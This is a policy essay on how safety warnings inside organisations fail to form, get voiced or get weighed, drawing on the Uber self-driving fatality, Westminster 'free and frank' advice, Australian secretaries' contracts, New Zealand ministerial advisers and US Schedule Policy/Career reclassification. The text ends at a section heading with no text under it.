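# Keeping dissenting safety advice alive inside organisations that deploy powerful AI

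## What frank advice is and how it gets lost

Dissenting safety advice is a warning from someone inside an organisation that what it is doing or plans to do is unsafe or unlawful, given to people who would rather not hear it. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed the division's head and six other executives and lawyers. He said the division's test cars were "routinely in accidents" and that it should cut the fleet by up to 85 per cent. Uber kept testing, and five days later one of the cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

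Miller had identified much of what was wrong. He had complained that several backup drivers lacked proper vetting or training and that senior managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks, as the BBC reported in *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He also wanted a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The driver in Tempe was alone and looking towards her phone. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed her distraction first, then Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture".

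Uber could have stopped road testing in the five days between Miller's warning and the crash, since it stopped all road testing the day after the crash. Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018) reports that Uber took up Miller's points in an internal safety review after Herzberg's death.

Miller was giving advice, which is easy to confuse with a veto, a policy argument or an outside report. He could ask for a smaller fleet but had no power to ground it. He made claims about what the cars and drivers were doing, which investigators could later check, whereas a colleague who thought Uber should get out of self-driving altogether would be arguing about what the company ought to want. He also wrote to his own bosses. An outside report, commonly called whistleblowing, takes a concern to a regulator, a legislature, a journalist or the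 public, and Miller's email became public only in December, when the news site The Information published it. These categories can overlap, because a safety warning usually includes some view about how much risk is worth running, and someone who gets no answer inside the organisation may take the concern outside.

### The duty of frank advice

Much of the thinking about unwelcome advice comes from governments on the British, or Westminster, model, where officials have a duty to give it. Frank advice is what decision-makers need to know, whether or not they want to hear it. In Britain and New Zealand people call it "free and frank", and in Australia "frank and fearless". Mulgan (2012), in *What Future for Free and Frank Advice?*, traces the arrangement behind it to the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1853, which recommended that Britain choose its officials by examination and promote them on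 merit. New Zealand wrote the same principles into its Public Service Act of 1912. Politicians gave up the power to hand out jobs and got officials' loyalty to the government of the day in return. An official who does not owe the minister her job can more safely tell him that his plan will fail.

Officials say what they think, ministers decide, and officials then carry out any lawful decision as if it were their own. Yong explains in *Bureaucracy and Distrust* (2025) that Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to base their advice on evidence and comply with the law, but that their primary duty under it is responsiveness, the readiness to do what the government of the day wants. Even the legal limit is weaker than it sounds. In 2024 the FDA, the senior civil servants' union, went to court over the Rwanda asylum law and officials' compliance with international law. The judge interpreted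 the code in light of ministers' responsibility to Parliament, and Yong expects ministers to win similar conflicts.

In *Mastering the art of free and frank advice*, Kibblewhite (2016), then head of the policy profession in New Zealand's government, explained the phrase to officials. "Free" means holding back no key evidence, but it does not mean free speech, since officials owe their candour to the minister in private. "Frank" means being honest about pitfalls and risks, though he added that some ways of putting a hard truth are smarter and more palatable than others.

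Mulgan thinks the boldness of frank advice is overrated. Many people speak bluntly to ministers, including their media advisers, but ministers cannot easily get advice that is factually accurate and balanced in judgement from anyone except officials. He considers respect for truth and evidence central to officials' duty, and their influence depends on it too. Ministers say "as my officials advise me" because listeners trust officials, and opposition politicians are quick to criticise a minister who has gone against departmental advice for the same reason.

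Overstating a safety warning makes it easier to dismiss. Miller wrote in his email that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. The NTSB's summary of company records lists 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about eighteen months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. The two counts may well cover different things, but an executive who wanted to set the email aside could have used the discrepancy as a reason. Being accurate doesn't require waiting for proof, though. Mulgan notes that officials, unlike academics, often have to advise before definitive evidence arrives.

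Tact can weaken a warning. Under New Zealand's official guidance, which the Office of the Auditor-General reproduces in *Free and frank advice to Ministers*, advisers should deliver hard truths "in the most constructive way possible", but it is hard to say where a constructive warning becomes a softened one. Practitioners also disagree about what the duty to give frank advice involves. *Loose Threads* (Te Kawa, 2026) describes a study of 58 participants that found six ways of understanding it. These differ, among other things, on whether to speak regardless of the political consequences or wait for the right moment.

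### Five steps, and what happens at each

For a warning to count, someone must form it, someone must voice it, and it must reach the decision-maker, who has to weigh it. Somebody must also record what happened. The warning can fail at any of these steps.

Some warnings never form because assessing the risk is nobody's full-time job. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB found that the head of operations had those duties on top of the rest of the job. In autumn 2017 the division cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Nobody had the sole job of asking what a lone driver would do after completing the same route 73 times, as the driver in Tempe had.

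Then the person who sees the danger has to speak. People may censor themselves without any order from above, withholding or softening advice because they fear how it will be received. In spring 2026 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, sacked Olly Robbins, the top official at the Foreign Office, over the vetting of Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. Robbins told a parliamentary committee that Downing Street had put him under sustained pressure to hurry the appointment. Te Kawa recounts that Dave Penman, who leads the FDA union, said the prime minister had sent a "real chill" through the civil service. Starmer then emailed every official to affirm the value of "speaking truth to power". Penman's remark is weak evidence that any particular official kept quiet, but silence leaves few documents, so much of the evidence for it is indirect.

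Other warnings reach managers but not the people at the top. In Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated welfare-debt scheme, middle-ranking officials documented the legal risks, but their superiors kept the assessments from ministers.

When leaders hear advice and reject it, it is harder to be sure that they weighed it badly. In June 2025 OpenAI staff flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some employees urged the company's leaders to do so and the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that it showed no "credible or imminent plan" for serious harm. In February 2026 the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote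 to the town that he was "deeply sorry" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

The dispute is about what went into OpenAI's decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported claims that the company's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police. If the plaintiffs are right, the company gave more weight to its image than to the danger. OpenAI denies the claims, and if it is right, its leaders assessed the warning against a threshold and made a judgement that went terribly wrong, which can happen even where advice works well.

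Four young men died as a result of failures in an Australian home insulation programme. Kibblewhite said the records were so incomplete that nobody could tell afterwards whether officials had adequately warned ministers.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Of 100 dangers that someone inside could have spotted, 80 become warnings. People voice 64 of those, 51 reach the decision-maker, 41 get a proper hearing and 33 end up on record:

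0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The 80 per cent is invented, but the multiplication is instructive. Making one step perfect and leaving the other four alone raises the total only to 41 per cent. To get 80 per cent of warnings through, every step would have to work about 96 times in 100. (One could fairly stop counting at the hearing, since a warning that leaders heed has done its immediate work even if nobody writes it down.)

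If the steps are not independent, the share of warnings that gets through all five can be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, even if each step still passes 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the same warnings succeed at every step, and zero if each step stops a different fifth of the warnings.

In practice, the same kinds of warning probably tend to fail at every step. A warning that would delay something the boss badly wants is hard to voice, pass on and weigh fairly. Suppose half of all warnings are easy to heed and have a 95 per cent chance of clearing each of the five steps, while the other half are hard to heed and have a 65 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 80 per cent, and the share of warnings that clear all five rises from 33 to 44 per cent. But only 12 per cent of the hard-to-heed warnings get through, compared with 77 per cent of the easy ones.

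Staff who have watched leaders brush off one warning may not bother to give the next, so leaders who weigh advice badly one year may hear none the year after. An organisation that counts only the warnings its leaders receive might then find that they heed nearly all of them, because the count leaves out the warnings staff chose not to give.

Improving one step can also weaken another. Kibblewhite wanted advice on significant decisions to be in writing, but warned that officials who fear early publication will soften what they write. In 2012 Mulgan argued for keeping politically sensitive advice confidential, at least for a time, to protect ministers' trust in their officials. By 2024, Te Kawa reports, he was pointing out that senior Australian officials had worked in almost complete secrecy and had still failed to speak up. The Australian experience suggests that confidentiality, though it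 may be necessary for candour, is far from enough to produce it.

### Giving advice and heeding it

When a bad decision has no warning on file, outsiders cannot tell whether advisers kept quiet or leaders did not listen, yet the two failures need different remedies. Uber would have gained little from a campaign urging staff to speak up, because Miller had already spoken. A rule that leaders must answer every warning does nothing for an official who has decided not to send one.

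British rules bind officials to give honest advice much more firmly than they bind ministers to consider it. The Civil Service Code is part of officials' terms of employment, so contract law backs their duty to advise honestly. The Ministerial Code requires ministers to give "due weight" to impartial advice, but Yong points out that only convention holds them to it.

Where advisers are holding back, the likely remedies are safer jobs and a way to bypass their immediate boss. Department heads have an obvious reason to be cautious if the government can easily end their contracts. People disagree about how common holding back is. According to the Office of the Auditor-General, the New Zealand academics Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw interviewed 640 public servants and concluded that advice had become more guarded over time. Kibblewhite saw no decline in what officials say aloud and doubted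 there was ever a golden age, though he agreed that they write less down. In 2026 the head of New Zealand's policy profession cited a census figure of 71 per cent for confidence that agencies are free and frank with ministers, and said there was work to do.

When leaders do not heed advice, the adviser needs access to them and some claim to a reply. Political advisers may control access to the minister, or the relationship may have collapsed. Mulgan recalls that Kevin Rudd, as Australia's prime minister, went for months without meeting the head of his department. The Institute for Government's *When trust is lost* (2026) is about British ministers and their special advisers losing trust in officials. Civil Service World judged in *We need to talk about trust* (2026) that Starmer had failed to reset that relationship by the time his successor arrived.

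Even a willing listener has trouble knowing whom to believe. Ministers now hear from consultants, think tanks and lobby groups, all of whom bring evidence, and Mulgan argues that they need what he calls "meta-advice", advice on which advice to believe. An executive who hears from six confident experts and one worried one is in much the same position.

### The accountability objection

There is a serious argument against giving advisers more power. Leaders are accountable for what their organisation does, because voters can remove a government and a board can dismiss a chief executive. An adviser whom nobody can overrule or remove shares in the decision without being accountable for it, and can obstruct almost anything by finding one more risk or asking for one more study.

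Yong (2026), in *The Civil Service*, sets out the British case for giving ministers more control over officials, then argues against it. Danny Kruger, an MP for the Reform party, complains of a "mutinous bureaucracy" and would let ministers and their special advisers appoint and fire senior officials. Lord Maude, a Conservative, argued that ministers needed more power over officials for the sake of accountability, and Dominic Cummings, formerly Boris Johnson's chief adviser, has long complained of obstruction. The complaint has some force whatever one thinks of their politics. Mulgan, who is not hostile to officials, thought the balance had tipped too far towards the professionals when ministers faced their departments almost alone.

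Yong replies that the evidence of mutiny is weak. Kruger had cited one of Yong's lectures as a sign that officials were preparing to resist, but the lecture treated resistance as a hypothetical with little or no legitimacy. Yong also argues that the civil service promises the losers of an election that it will work for them too if they win the next one. He admits that none of his answers is entirely satisfactory, and this one does not apply to a company, which has no opposition waiting to take office. A company's critics can argue instead that the leaders of Uber's self-driving division answered to their board but not to Herzberg, who had no say in who ran it.

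The objection is strong against vetoes and jobs that nobody can lose, but much weaker against a duty to hear a warning and answer it, since a leader who has done both can still go ahead. Hearings still take time, a rival or plaintiff can use a written warning, and a rule against dismissing people for their advice can shelter someone who deserves dismissal for other reasons. How far to accept these drawbacks depends on how much harm ignoring a warning could do, and to whom.

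### AI developers and agencies that use AI

AI developers, and agencies that use AI, face the same problem, and insiders hold most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills reported what more than two dozen sources had told her, but her readers could not test the models themselves. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued publicly that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), but a resignation does not give anyone else the company's test results. In an agency, officials can see a system's error rates and the legal advice about it, while the person it assesses may see only a letter. Launches also come quickly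 and are worth a great deal of money, so a warning has little time to move up the organisation, and everyone who handles it has a reason to hope it is wrong. Uber was under a milder form of that pressure when it took the second person out of each car. It told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road.

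## Australia: department heads on fixed-term contracts

Contractualisation means replacing permanent tenure for senior officials with fixed-term or easily ended contracts. Australia did this to the heads of its federal departments, called secretaries. Australian officials mostly agree on the history, but they have argued for about thirty years over whether the risk of losing their jobs has made secretaries' advice to ministers less frank.

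### From permanent heads to contracts

The official in charge of an Australian department was called its "permanent head" until 1984, when Bob Hawke's government dropped the title. Under Hawke, department heads, known as secretaries, still had the same tenure as every other public servant, though they could be moved to another department after five years in a job (Podger 2024, *Further Reform of the Australian Public Service*). A secretary who fell out with a minister could lose the department but stay in the public service.

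That protection ended with the introduction of fixed-term contracts, which *Peter Shergold: modern mandarins, fearful and politicised* (Shergold, 2014) dates to 1994. Secretaries gave up tenure for higher pay. Podger, who headed three departments and later became Public Service Commissioner, says nobody has ever justified the exchange as sensible personnel policy.

Governments soon used their new freedom to dismiss secretaries. John Howard dismissed six after winning office in 1996 (Shandil 2016). Tony Ayers, then head of the Defence department, warned publicly that officials tend to give ministers the advice they want to hear once those officials believe they can lose their jobs for no apparent reason. Ayers's successor, Paul Barratt, was dismissed in 1999. He challenged the decision in court, and the judges held that a minister's loss of trust and confidence in a secretary was reason enough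 for dismissal. In 2013 Tony Abbott removed three more secretaries, Blair Comley, Andrew Metcalfe and Don Russell, within hours of taking office. Shergold wrote in 2014 that Australian secretaries, unlike their counterparts in other Westminster systems, kept their positions only as long as the prime minister wanted them to.

### How a contract could change advice

A minister who dislikes a secretary's warnings can let the secretary's term run out, with no need for a sacking or a finding of incompetence or misconduct. Podger complains that governments apply no standard of merit when a term ends. He adds that secretaries who expect no further appointment are likely to spend much of their last year looking for other work.

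Performance pay, which the government introduced for secretaries in 1999 and later dropped, gave them another reason to please ministers. *The Role of Departmental Secretaries* (Podger 2009) lists the criteria: support for the minister, support for the government as a whole, management, leadership and promotion of the service's values, with implementation of government decisions added later. A secretary who warns a minister that her favourite programme is unlawful is supporting her, but she may not see it that way when asked to assess the secretary's support.

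Then there is the salary. In Pearls and Irritations' *Essential APS reform*, published in September 2025, Podger puts the compensation for lost tenure at 20 per cent. Take an invented case in which a tenured secretary would earn 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. On contract the same person earns 120 a year, which makes 600 over a five-year term and another 600 if the government reappoints. Someone who has to leave finds other work at 60 a year, or 300 over the second five years. If *p* is the chance of reappointment, the contract matches tenure when

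600 + 600*p* + 300(1 − *p*) = 1,000, so *p* = 1/3

A secretary with better than a one-in-three chance of reappointment therefore comes out ahead on average, and the bargain might be fair. But it does not encourage frank advice, because the secretary receives the extra 20 per cent whether blunt or not. The higher salary also increases the loss from not being reappointed, which in this example is 300 rather than the 200 it would have been at the old salary.

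Only secretaries lost their tenure, so the contracts cannot directly explain caution among the officials below them. Podger argues that when secretaries temper their advice, other senior staff follow their example, which seems to him to have happened in the Robodebt affair. Dismissals can also make people who keep their jobs more cautious. Shergold quotes the political scientist Patrick Weller's remark that "firing a secretary every now and again has a salutary effect", and Dave Penman described much the same effect, with less approval, as the "chill" that followed Olly Robbins's sacking.

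### Why a reasonable boss ends up with yes men

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) shows that this can happen even when the boss is neither vain nor a bully. In the model, the boss wants the truth but cannot observe it when she decides how to reward the subordinate who looked for it. Her own opinion has some value, so she compares the subordinate's report with that. This is a sensible way to catch people who have done no work, since a careful report should usually be closer to her view than a careless one. But the subordinate can also get close to her view by guessing it.

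A stripped-down version needs five letters. Let *a* be the adviser's honest estimate of some risk, *g* the adviser's best guess at the boss's own estimate, and *r* the figure the adviser reports. Let *k* stand for how heavily the boss penalises reports that differ from her opinion, and *c* for how much the adviser dislikes misreporting. (The dislike of misreporting is an addition to Prendergast's model, which concerns the way pay that motivates people to gather information also motivates them to conform.) The adviser chooses *r* to make this sum as small as possible:

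*k*(*r* − *g*)² + *c*(*r* − *a*)²

The answer is

*r* = *a* + [*k*/(*k* + *c*)] × (*g* − *a*)

The adviser starts from the honest estimate and moves a fraction *k*/(*k* + *c*) of the way towards what the boss probably thinks. This shading grows as the incentive *k* gets stronger.

In a made-up example, a secretary thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the courts will strike down a programme, and guesses that the minister would put it at 10 per cent. With no incentive to agree, the secretary reports 40. If *c* is 3, the report falls to 32.5 when *k* is 1, 25 when *k* is 3, and 17.5 when *k* is 9. A minister who would pause the programme for any risk above 30 per cent would pause it in the first two cases and go ahead in the other two.

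Imitation makes this much worse. Suppose *k* is only 1, so that everyone shades by a quarter, but the estimate passes from an analyst through a division head to the secretary. The analyst writes 32.5, the division head passes on about 27, and the secretary tells the minister about 23. Each edit is modest, but the estimate is now well below the level at which the minister would have stopped. She cannot correct for the shading without knowing how far each person shaded and what each of them thought she believed.

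The formula includes how much of the adviser's future depends on the boss's opinion, but not the length of the contract. A five-year term that the prime minister may or may not renew makes that dependence large. A permanent official who wants a promotion also has a *k* above zero, as does a safety engineer whose bonus depends on the head of product. The model also implies an easy precaution. The boss can keep her opinion to herself until she has heard the advice, so that the adviser has little to slant the advice towards.

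Prendergast's logic is limited because some bosses reward people for disagreeing with them. A minister once hurt by a problem that was hidden from her might well reappoint the secretary who told her about the next one.

### Podger against Shergold

Podger set out his case in *What really happens* (2007), drawing on his own experience of being appointed, reappointed and not reappointed, and of receiving and not receiving performance pay. He first became a secretary at the end of 1993, after 25 years in the public service, and as commissioner from 2002 he helped with other secretaries' appointments and pay. Few people have had such varied experience of the system, but his account is better evidence of how governments decided about his job than of what other secretaries would have told their ministers if their jobs had been more secure.

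His critics sometimes overstate his claim. He wrote in 2024 that contracts create a poor environment for frank advice, but that some secretaries may not be affected at all, and that restoring tenure would remove an impediment without guaranteeing good advice. Twenty-eight former senior officials commended the paper to the government, though he had not asked them to endorse every proposal. Their support is good evidence that many experienced people share his worry, but it doesn't show how often contracts make advice less frank.

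Shergold, himself a former commissioner, ran the prime minister's department under Howard, who asked him to take the job in 2002. He answers that frank advice is "more a matter of personal conviction and courage than contract and remuneration", and that the confidential advice he and others gave ministers stayed professional, impartial and, where necessary, robust. In the model's terms, Podger is talking about *k* and Shergold about *c*. How much a secretary shades advice depends on the ratio between the two. A brave secretary on a bad contract may be as frank as a timid one with tenure, so both men can be right.

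Shergold supports his view with the account of James Button, who worked in the prime minister's department in 2009–10 and later wrote a book about it. Button found senior officials proud of their independence. When a discussion with the prime minister's adviser turned to politics, he heard a deputy secretary tell the adviser, "That's for you to decide, not us". The story is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Podger, only secretaries lost the ordinary protections against dismissal, so the deputy would have kept them. Declining to give political advice is also much easier than telling a prime minister that his plan will fail.

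A joke that Shergold repeats is better evidence for his view. Weller took it from an anonymous official in 1980: "To object once is stupid, twice is desirable and three times is suicidal." The official said this four years before the permanent heads lost their title and well before anyone signed a contract, so tenure evidently had not made officials feel safe to keep objecting.

Shergold also points to other changes that could make advice more cautious. Senate committees began questioning officials in the 1970s, freedom of information law took effect in 1982, and round-the-clock news outlets now expect instant answers. He thinks these changes have constrained senior officials much more than employment conditions have. If a comparison showed that advice was blander in 2010 than in 1980, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

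His argument is least convincing on dismissal. He sees nothing political in ending the contract of a secretary who, in the minister's judgement, lacks qualities such as leadership or good people skills. But a secretary who raises the same legal problem for the third time can easily seem to a busy minister to have poor people skills. If the secretaries who object most often are the most likely to lose their posts, those at the top of government will become less courageous as a group, even if no individual's character changes.

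Each man's conclusion fits his career, since Podger was not reappointed and Shergold got the top job with a reputation as a "can-do" secretary. Both views still deserve consideration, but evidence from other sources would help. By 2025 their views had moved closer in one respect, as Podger was attributing the lack of frank advice in Robodebt and other recent failures to weakness of character as well as to the contract system.

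### The search for a measurement

Haidar and Spooner (2007), in *Trustees, Neutrals or Hired Guns*, tried to measure what others had only asserted, though in local councils, not federal departments. They sent a questionnaire to about 650 senior council officers across Australia and got 141 replies. Three-quarters of those who replied were on fixed-term contracts. When asked whether they framed and limited their policy advice to suit councillors' political interests, 96 per cent said no, and 93 per cent said no when the question specified pressure from councillors.

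Haidar and Spooner's survey is weak evidence against Podger. They conclude that their data do not support a link between fixed terms and compliance, but the data could hardly have shown one. Only three respondents (2.1 per cent) admitted to shaping advice under pressure, and only about 34 respondents had continuing jobs. The tables do not compare fixed-term with continuing employees, and three admissions would be too few for a useful comparison. Roughly four-fifths of the officers never replied. Those who did were describing their own integrity, and someone who softens advice out of habit may see it as good judgement.

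Some 71 per cent of the officers thought it unlikely that they would lose their jobs, and 88 per cent expected to find another if they did. Haidar and Spooner suggest that officers felt free not to comply because they felt safe. This explanation supports Podger's argument more than it weakens it, because it implies that compliance depends on how insecure people feel. A secretary who has watched a new prime minister remove three colleagues in an afternoon has more reason to feel insecure than a council officer who expects to find another job.

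Earlier research summarised by Haidar and Spooner gives their findings limited support. Weller and John Wanna concluded in 1997 that the new employment terms had not really affected the advice federal officials gave ministers, but the contracts had begun only three years earlier. A 1985 study of 484 American government employees found no strong relation between job security and involvement in the organisation, though involvement is not the same as candour.

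Nearly all the evidence about the secretaries themselves is testimony, and the measurements come from self-reports in local government. No published study appears to compare the advice of tenured secretaries with that of secretaries on contract. Researchers could attempt one by taking old briefing papers from before and after 1994, removing the dates, mixing them, and having readers score how plainly each paper states the main risk. Officials' growing reluctance to write things down would complicate the result, but it would still be better evidence than more memoirs.

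### New Zealand's buffer

New Zealand's department heads, called chief executives, also serve fixed terms, but their employer is the Public Service Commissioner, as Scoop's *Sir Brian Roche New Public Service Commissioner* notes. Australia's are appointed on the prime minister's advice. The Commissioner or the deputy chairs the panel that selects New Zealand's chief executives. The government can insist on its own candidate only through a formal direction from the Governor-General, which the panel's chair must publish in the official Gazette.

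Under the yes-men model, having someone other than the minister judge the chief executive ought to help, because the chief executive then gains less by guessing the minister's opinion. Some incentive to guess would remain, since a commissioner will want to know whether the two can work together. Complaints have also continued under this arrangement, which New Zealand already had when Eichbaum and Shaw concluded that advice there had grown more guarded.

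New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026*, which came into force on 3 June 2026, weakens the buffer. Until then, the authorities could reappoint a chief executive at the end of a term without a contest. Now a chief executive who wants to stay must apply for the job again. Inside Government (2025) reported that the government wanted to remove the option of uncontested reappointment so that selection would be competitive and draw on the widest pool of talent.

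The opposition Labour Party objected that this might leave chief executives beholden to the minister of the day. The Governance and Administration Committee's *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025) includes Labour's dissent and records that 68 of 94 submitters opposed the bill and five supported it. Labour overstated the minister's role when it described the decision as reappointment by the minister, because the Act still requires the Commissioner to act independently in decisions about individual chief executives, apart from specified exceptions that include appointment and removal. An open contest makes reappointment uncertain where it had been likely, and Podger thinks uncertainty about the job makes people careful, though a contest could help a frank chief executive whose rivals are plainly worse.

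In a less noticed change that may matter more, the Act now requires the Commissioner to consult the minister and consider the minister's recommendations when setting a chief executive's performance targets and reviewing the results. The minister who receives the advice therefore has a say in assessing the chief executive who gives it. The Act also allows fixed-term appointments to the small group of officials who advise the prime minister directly. The government says this is meant to develop leaders and keep a good mix of skills, while Labour fears that a prime minister could use the power to get only welcome advice.

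### Stalled reform in Australia

Podger's 2024 proposals would restore tenure to Australian departmental secretaries and remove the 20 per cent pay loading that compensates them for its loss. A minister could still have a secretary moved from a department after consulting the prime minister and receiving a joint report from the Public Service Commissioner and the head of the prime minister's department. The government would then have to look for a comparable post for the secretary, and could dismiss them only for redundancy, incompetence, ill health or misconduct. Podger also proposes that the commissioner co-write the advice on appointments. The head of the prime minister's department currently provides this advice, and Podger considers that official more exposed than most to political pressure.

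The Labor government that took office in 2022 had promised to restore the public service's independence, and it accepted all but one of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. But its 2024 amendments to the Public Service Act left out most of the changes to secretaries' appointments that an independent review had recommended in 2019. The minister, Katy Gallagher, promised further reform, but the next official issues paper did not mention the omitted changes. Podger noted in his *Submission to Australian Public Service Commission* that a government could still end a secretary's appointment at any time for any reason. By September 2025 he feared that ministers had given up on further reform, though he had heard rumours that many serving secretaries would accept his proposed exchange, including the pay cut. No bill to restore tenure appears to have followed.

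New state governments also change department heads. On 1 December 2026 Victoria's new government named heads for six departments and said it had kept the heads of three others. Its announcement, *A fresh start for the Victorian Public Service* (Premier of Victoria, 2026), called frank and fearless advice "essential for good government". It does not explain how the previous heads left, so it would be unfair to count them all as dismissals.

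### The American reclassification

The United States has applied the same idea much further down the hierarchy. On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an order moving about 8,000 senior career officials into Schedule Policy/Career (formerly Schedule F), a category whose members can be fired for any reason (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). The Economic Policy Institute notes that the underlying rule, which the government's personnel office issued in February, would allow the government to reclassify about 50,000 people, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce.

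The administration makes an American version of the accountability objection, arguing that officials who influence policy should not be able to use civil service protections to obstruct an elected president. Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office, said that disagreement has consequences only if it leads officials to "actively thwart or undermine" the administration's priorities, according to FEDmanager. That position is close, in principle, to the Westminster bargain.

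The difficulty is that an official's own agency first decides whether she was giving advice or obstructing. Reclassified staff can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body, though they can still go to court over discrimination or retaliation. Defense One (2026) reported that their complaints about wrongdoing go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. If an official writes that a programme is probably unlawful and asks for a pause while lawyers review it, she may think she is giving advice while her boss thinks she is obstructing.

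In Australia, the contracts could affect officials below the secretary only if those officials copied the secretary's behaviour. The American order applies directly to many of the people who would write a warning or pass it on. It also gives researchers an opportunity that Australia missed, because thousands of officials lost their protections on a known date while others in similar jobs kept theirs. Asking both groups the same questions in an anonymous survey each year would provide better evidence about how tenure affects candour than the past thirty years of argument have.

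The courts may still undo the change. Opponents argue in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, that Congress allowed presidents to exclude political appointees, but not career employees, from civil service protections. In October, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration in a separate dispute over "Article II" firings. The administration had defended the firings by arguing that civil service law usurps presidential power. Wagner (2026), in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, reported Furman's view that accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system.

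## New Zealand: advisers who control access to ministers

An official with secure tenure can write a blunt warning, but someone else may decide whether the minister reads it. In New Zealand that person is often a ministerial adviser. Ministers choose these political appointees, who, unlike officials, do not have to be impartial. Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw, the academics who concluded that advice there had grown more guarded, have studied ministerial advisers since 2003, and Eichbaum used to be one.

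Eichbaum told BusinessDesk, a New Zealand news outlet, about a paper he received early in Helen Clark's government, when he worked for the employment minister, Steve Maharey. The government had promised to raise the minimum wage for younger workers. The Department of Labour, unasked, sent an analysis of how this might affect youth employment. Standard economics at the time predicted that more young people would be out of work. Eichbaum rang the department and more or less asked whether the paper could disappear. Maharey received it anyway. At the next weekly meeting with the minister, the department's chief executive, John Chetwin, gently explained to Eichbaum what free and frank advice meant. Eichbaum now looks back on the call "with a sense of shame".

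The paper reached the minister because the department would not withdraw it. Chetwin also saw the minister every week, so an adviser who withheld a paper might have been found out.

### From career staff to political appointees

Until the mid-1980s, non-political public servants ran New Zealand ministers' offices. The senior private secretary came from a pool at the Department of Internal Affairs and stayed when the government changed, so a new minister inherited someone who already knew the heads of departments. Press secretaries also came from a pool. Eichbaum and Shaw (2017), in *Research suggests public service advice no longer 'free and frank'*, write that most of the staff are now political appointees. In most offices the only exceptions are private secretaries seconded from departments, and they have heard that these secretaries now merely pass papers along.

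Ministerial advisers became standard in New Zealand without anyone planning it. Eichbaum and Shaw (2007) report in *Ministerial Advisers, Politicization and the Retreat from Westminster* that ministers in the late 1980s decided for themselves whether to have an adviser. By 2006 every minister's office had one. The number of political staff, excluding press staff, rose from 15 in 1998 to 29 in 2005.

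Ministers had good reasons for wanting these advisers. The state sector reforms of the late 1980s treated ministers as buyers of services from their departments, so they needed some advice from outside those departments. Proportional representation then made coalition and minority governments the norm, and ministers needed someone to bargain with the other parties, which impartial officials could not do. *Bargains, compacts and conventions in the core executive* (Shaw and Eichbaum, 2017) adds that ministers faced harder policy problems, a more hostile press and far more to read.

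Advisers negotiate with coalition partners, tell officials which parts of a policy the minister will not give up, question departments' proposals and summarise information for the minister. They lose their jobs when the minister does. They work beside the minister in the Beehive, the executive building next to Parliament, while the department is elsewhere.

For years few rules applied specifically to ministerial advisers. An Internal Affairs code required them to give ministers "honest and impartial advice", although ministers had hired them to do the opposite. The State Services Commission (now the Public Service Commission) issued the first formal guidance for advisers in September 2017.

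### The text and the door

An adviser who dislikes a warning can press officials to change it before it reaches the minister, which Eichbaum and Shaw call "substantive" politicisation. In what they call "procedural" politicisation, the adviser interferes with how the warning reaches the minister without changing the text, by holding the paper back, keeping its writers out of the minister's office or disparaging their competence to the minister.

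Shaw and Eichbaum (2020) argue in *From ménage à trois back to pas de deux* that advisers can stop officials' advice from reaching the minister more easily than they can change its content. Officials write the department's advice, so an adviser who wants it toned down needs their cooperation, which they can refuse. But an adviser who has the minister's trust and a place in the minister's office can keep the same paper off the minister's desk without the officials' help.

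The line between content and path is not perfectly sharp. In 2007 Eichbaum and Shaw classed meddling in a department's operations as interference with content, but in their 2020 paper they classed meddling in its internal workings under path. An adviser who controls the path can also influence content, because officials who expect the adviser to block a paper may rewrite it until it is acceptable. In the yes-men model, they would then be shading their estimate towards the adviser's opinion as well as the minister's.

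One official who answered the 2017 survey described an adviser who did nearly all of this. She refused to let papers she disliked go to the minister, limited the issues that advice could cover, and sometimes insisted on off-the-record oral briefings instead of written advice. A warning given in such a briefing might reach the minister, but there would be no written record of it.

An adviser can also affect how a minister interprets written advice without editing it. Advisers explain officials' views to ministers and ministers' views to officials, and a single introductory sentence can make a serious warning sound like routine departmental caution.

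Shaw and Eichbaum base their case that blocking is easier mainly on where people sit and whom they answer to. They say that a proper test would compare how often advisers do each thing. Officials in their first survey seemed more bothered about process than about the content of advice, but the fixed-response questions had mostly asked about process.

### What officials said in 2005 and 2017

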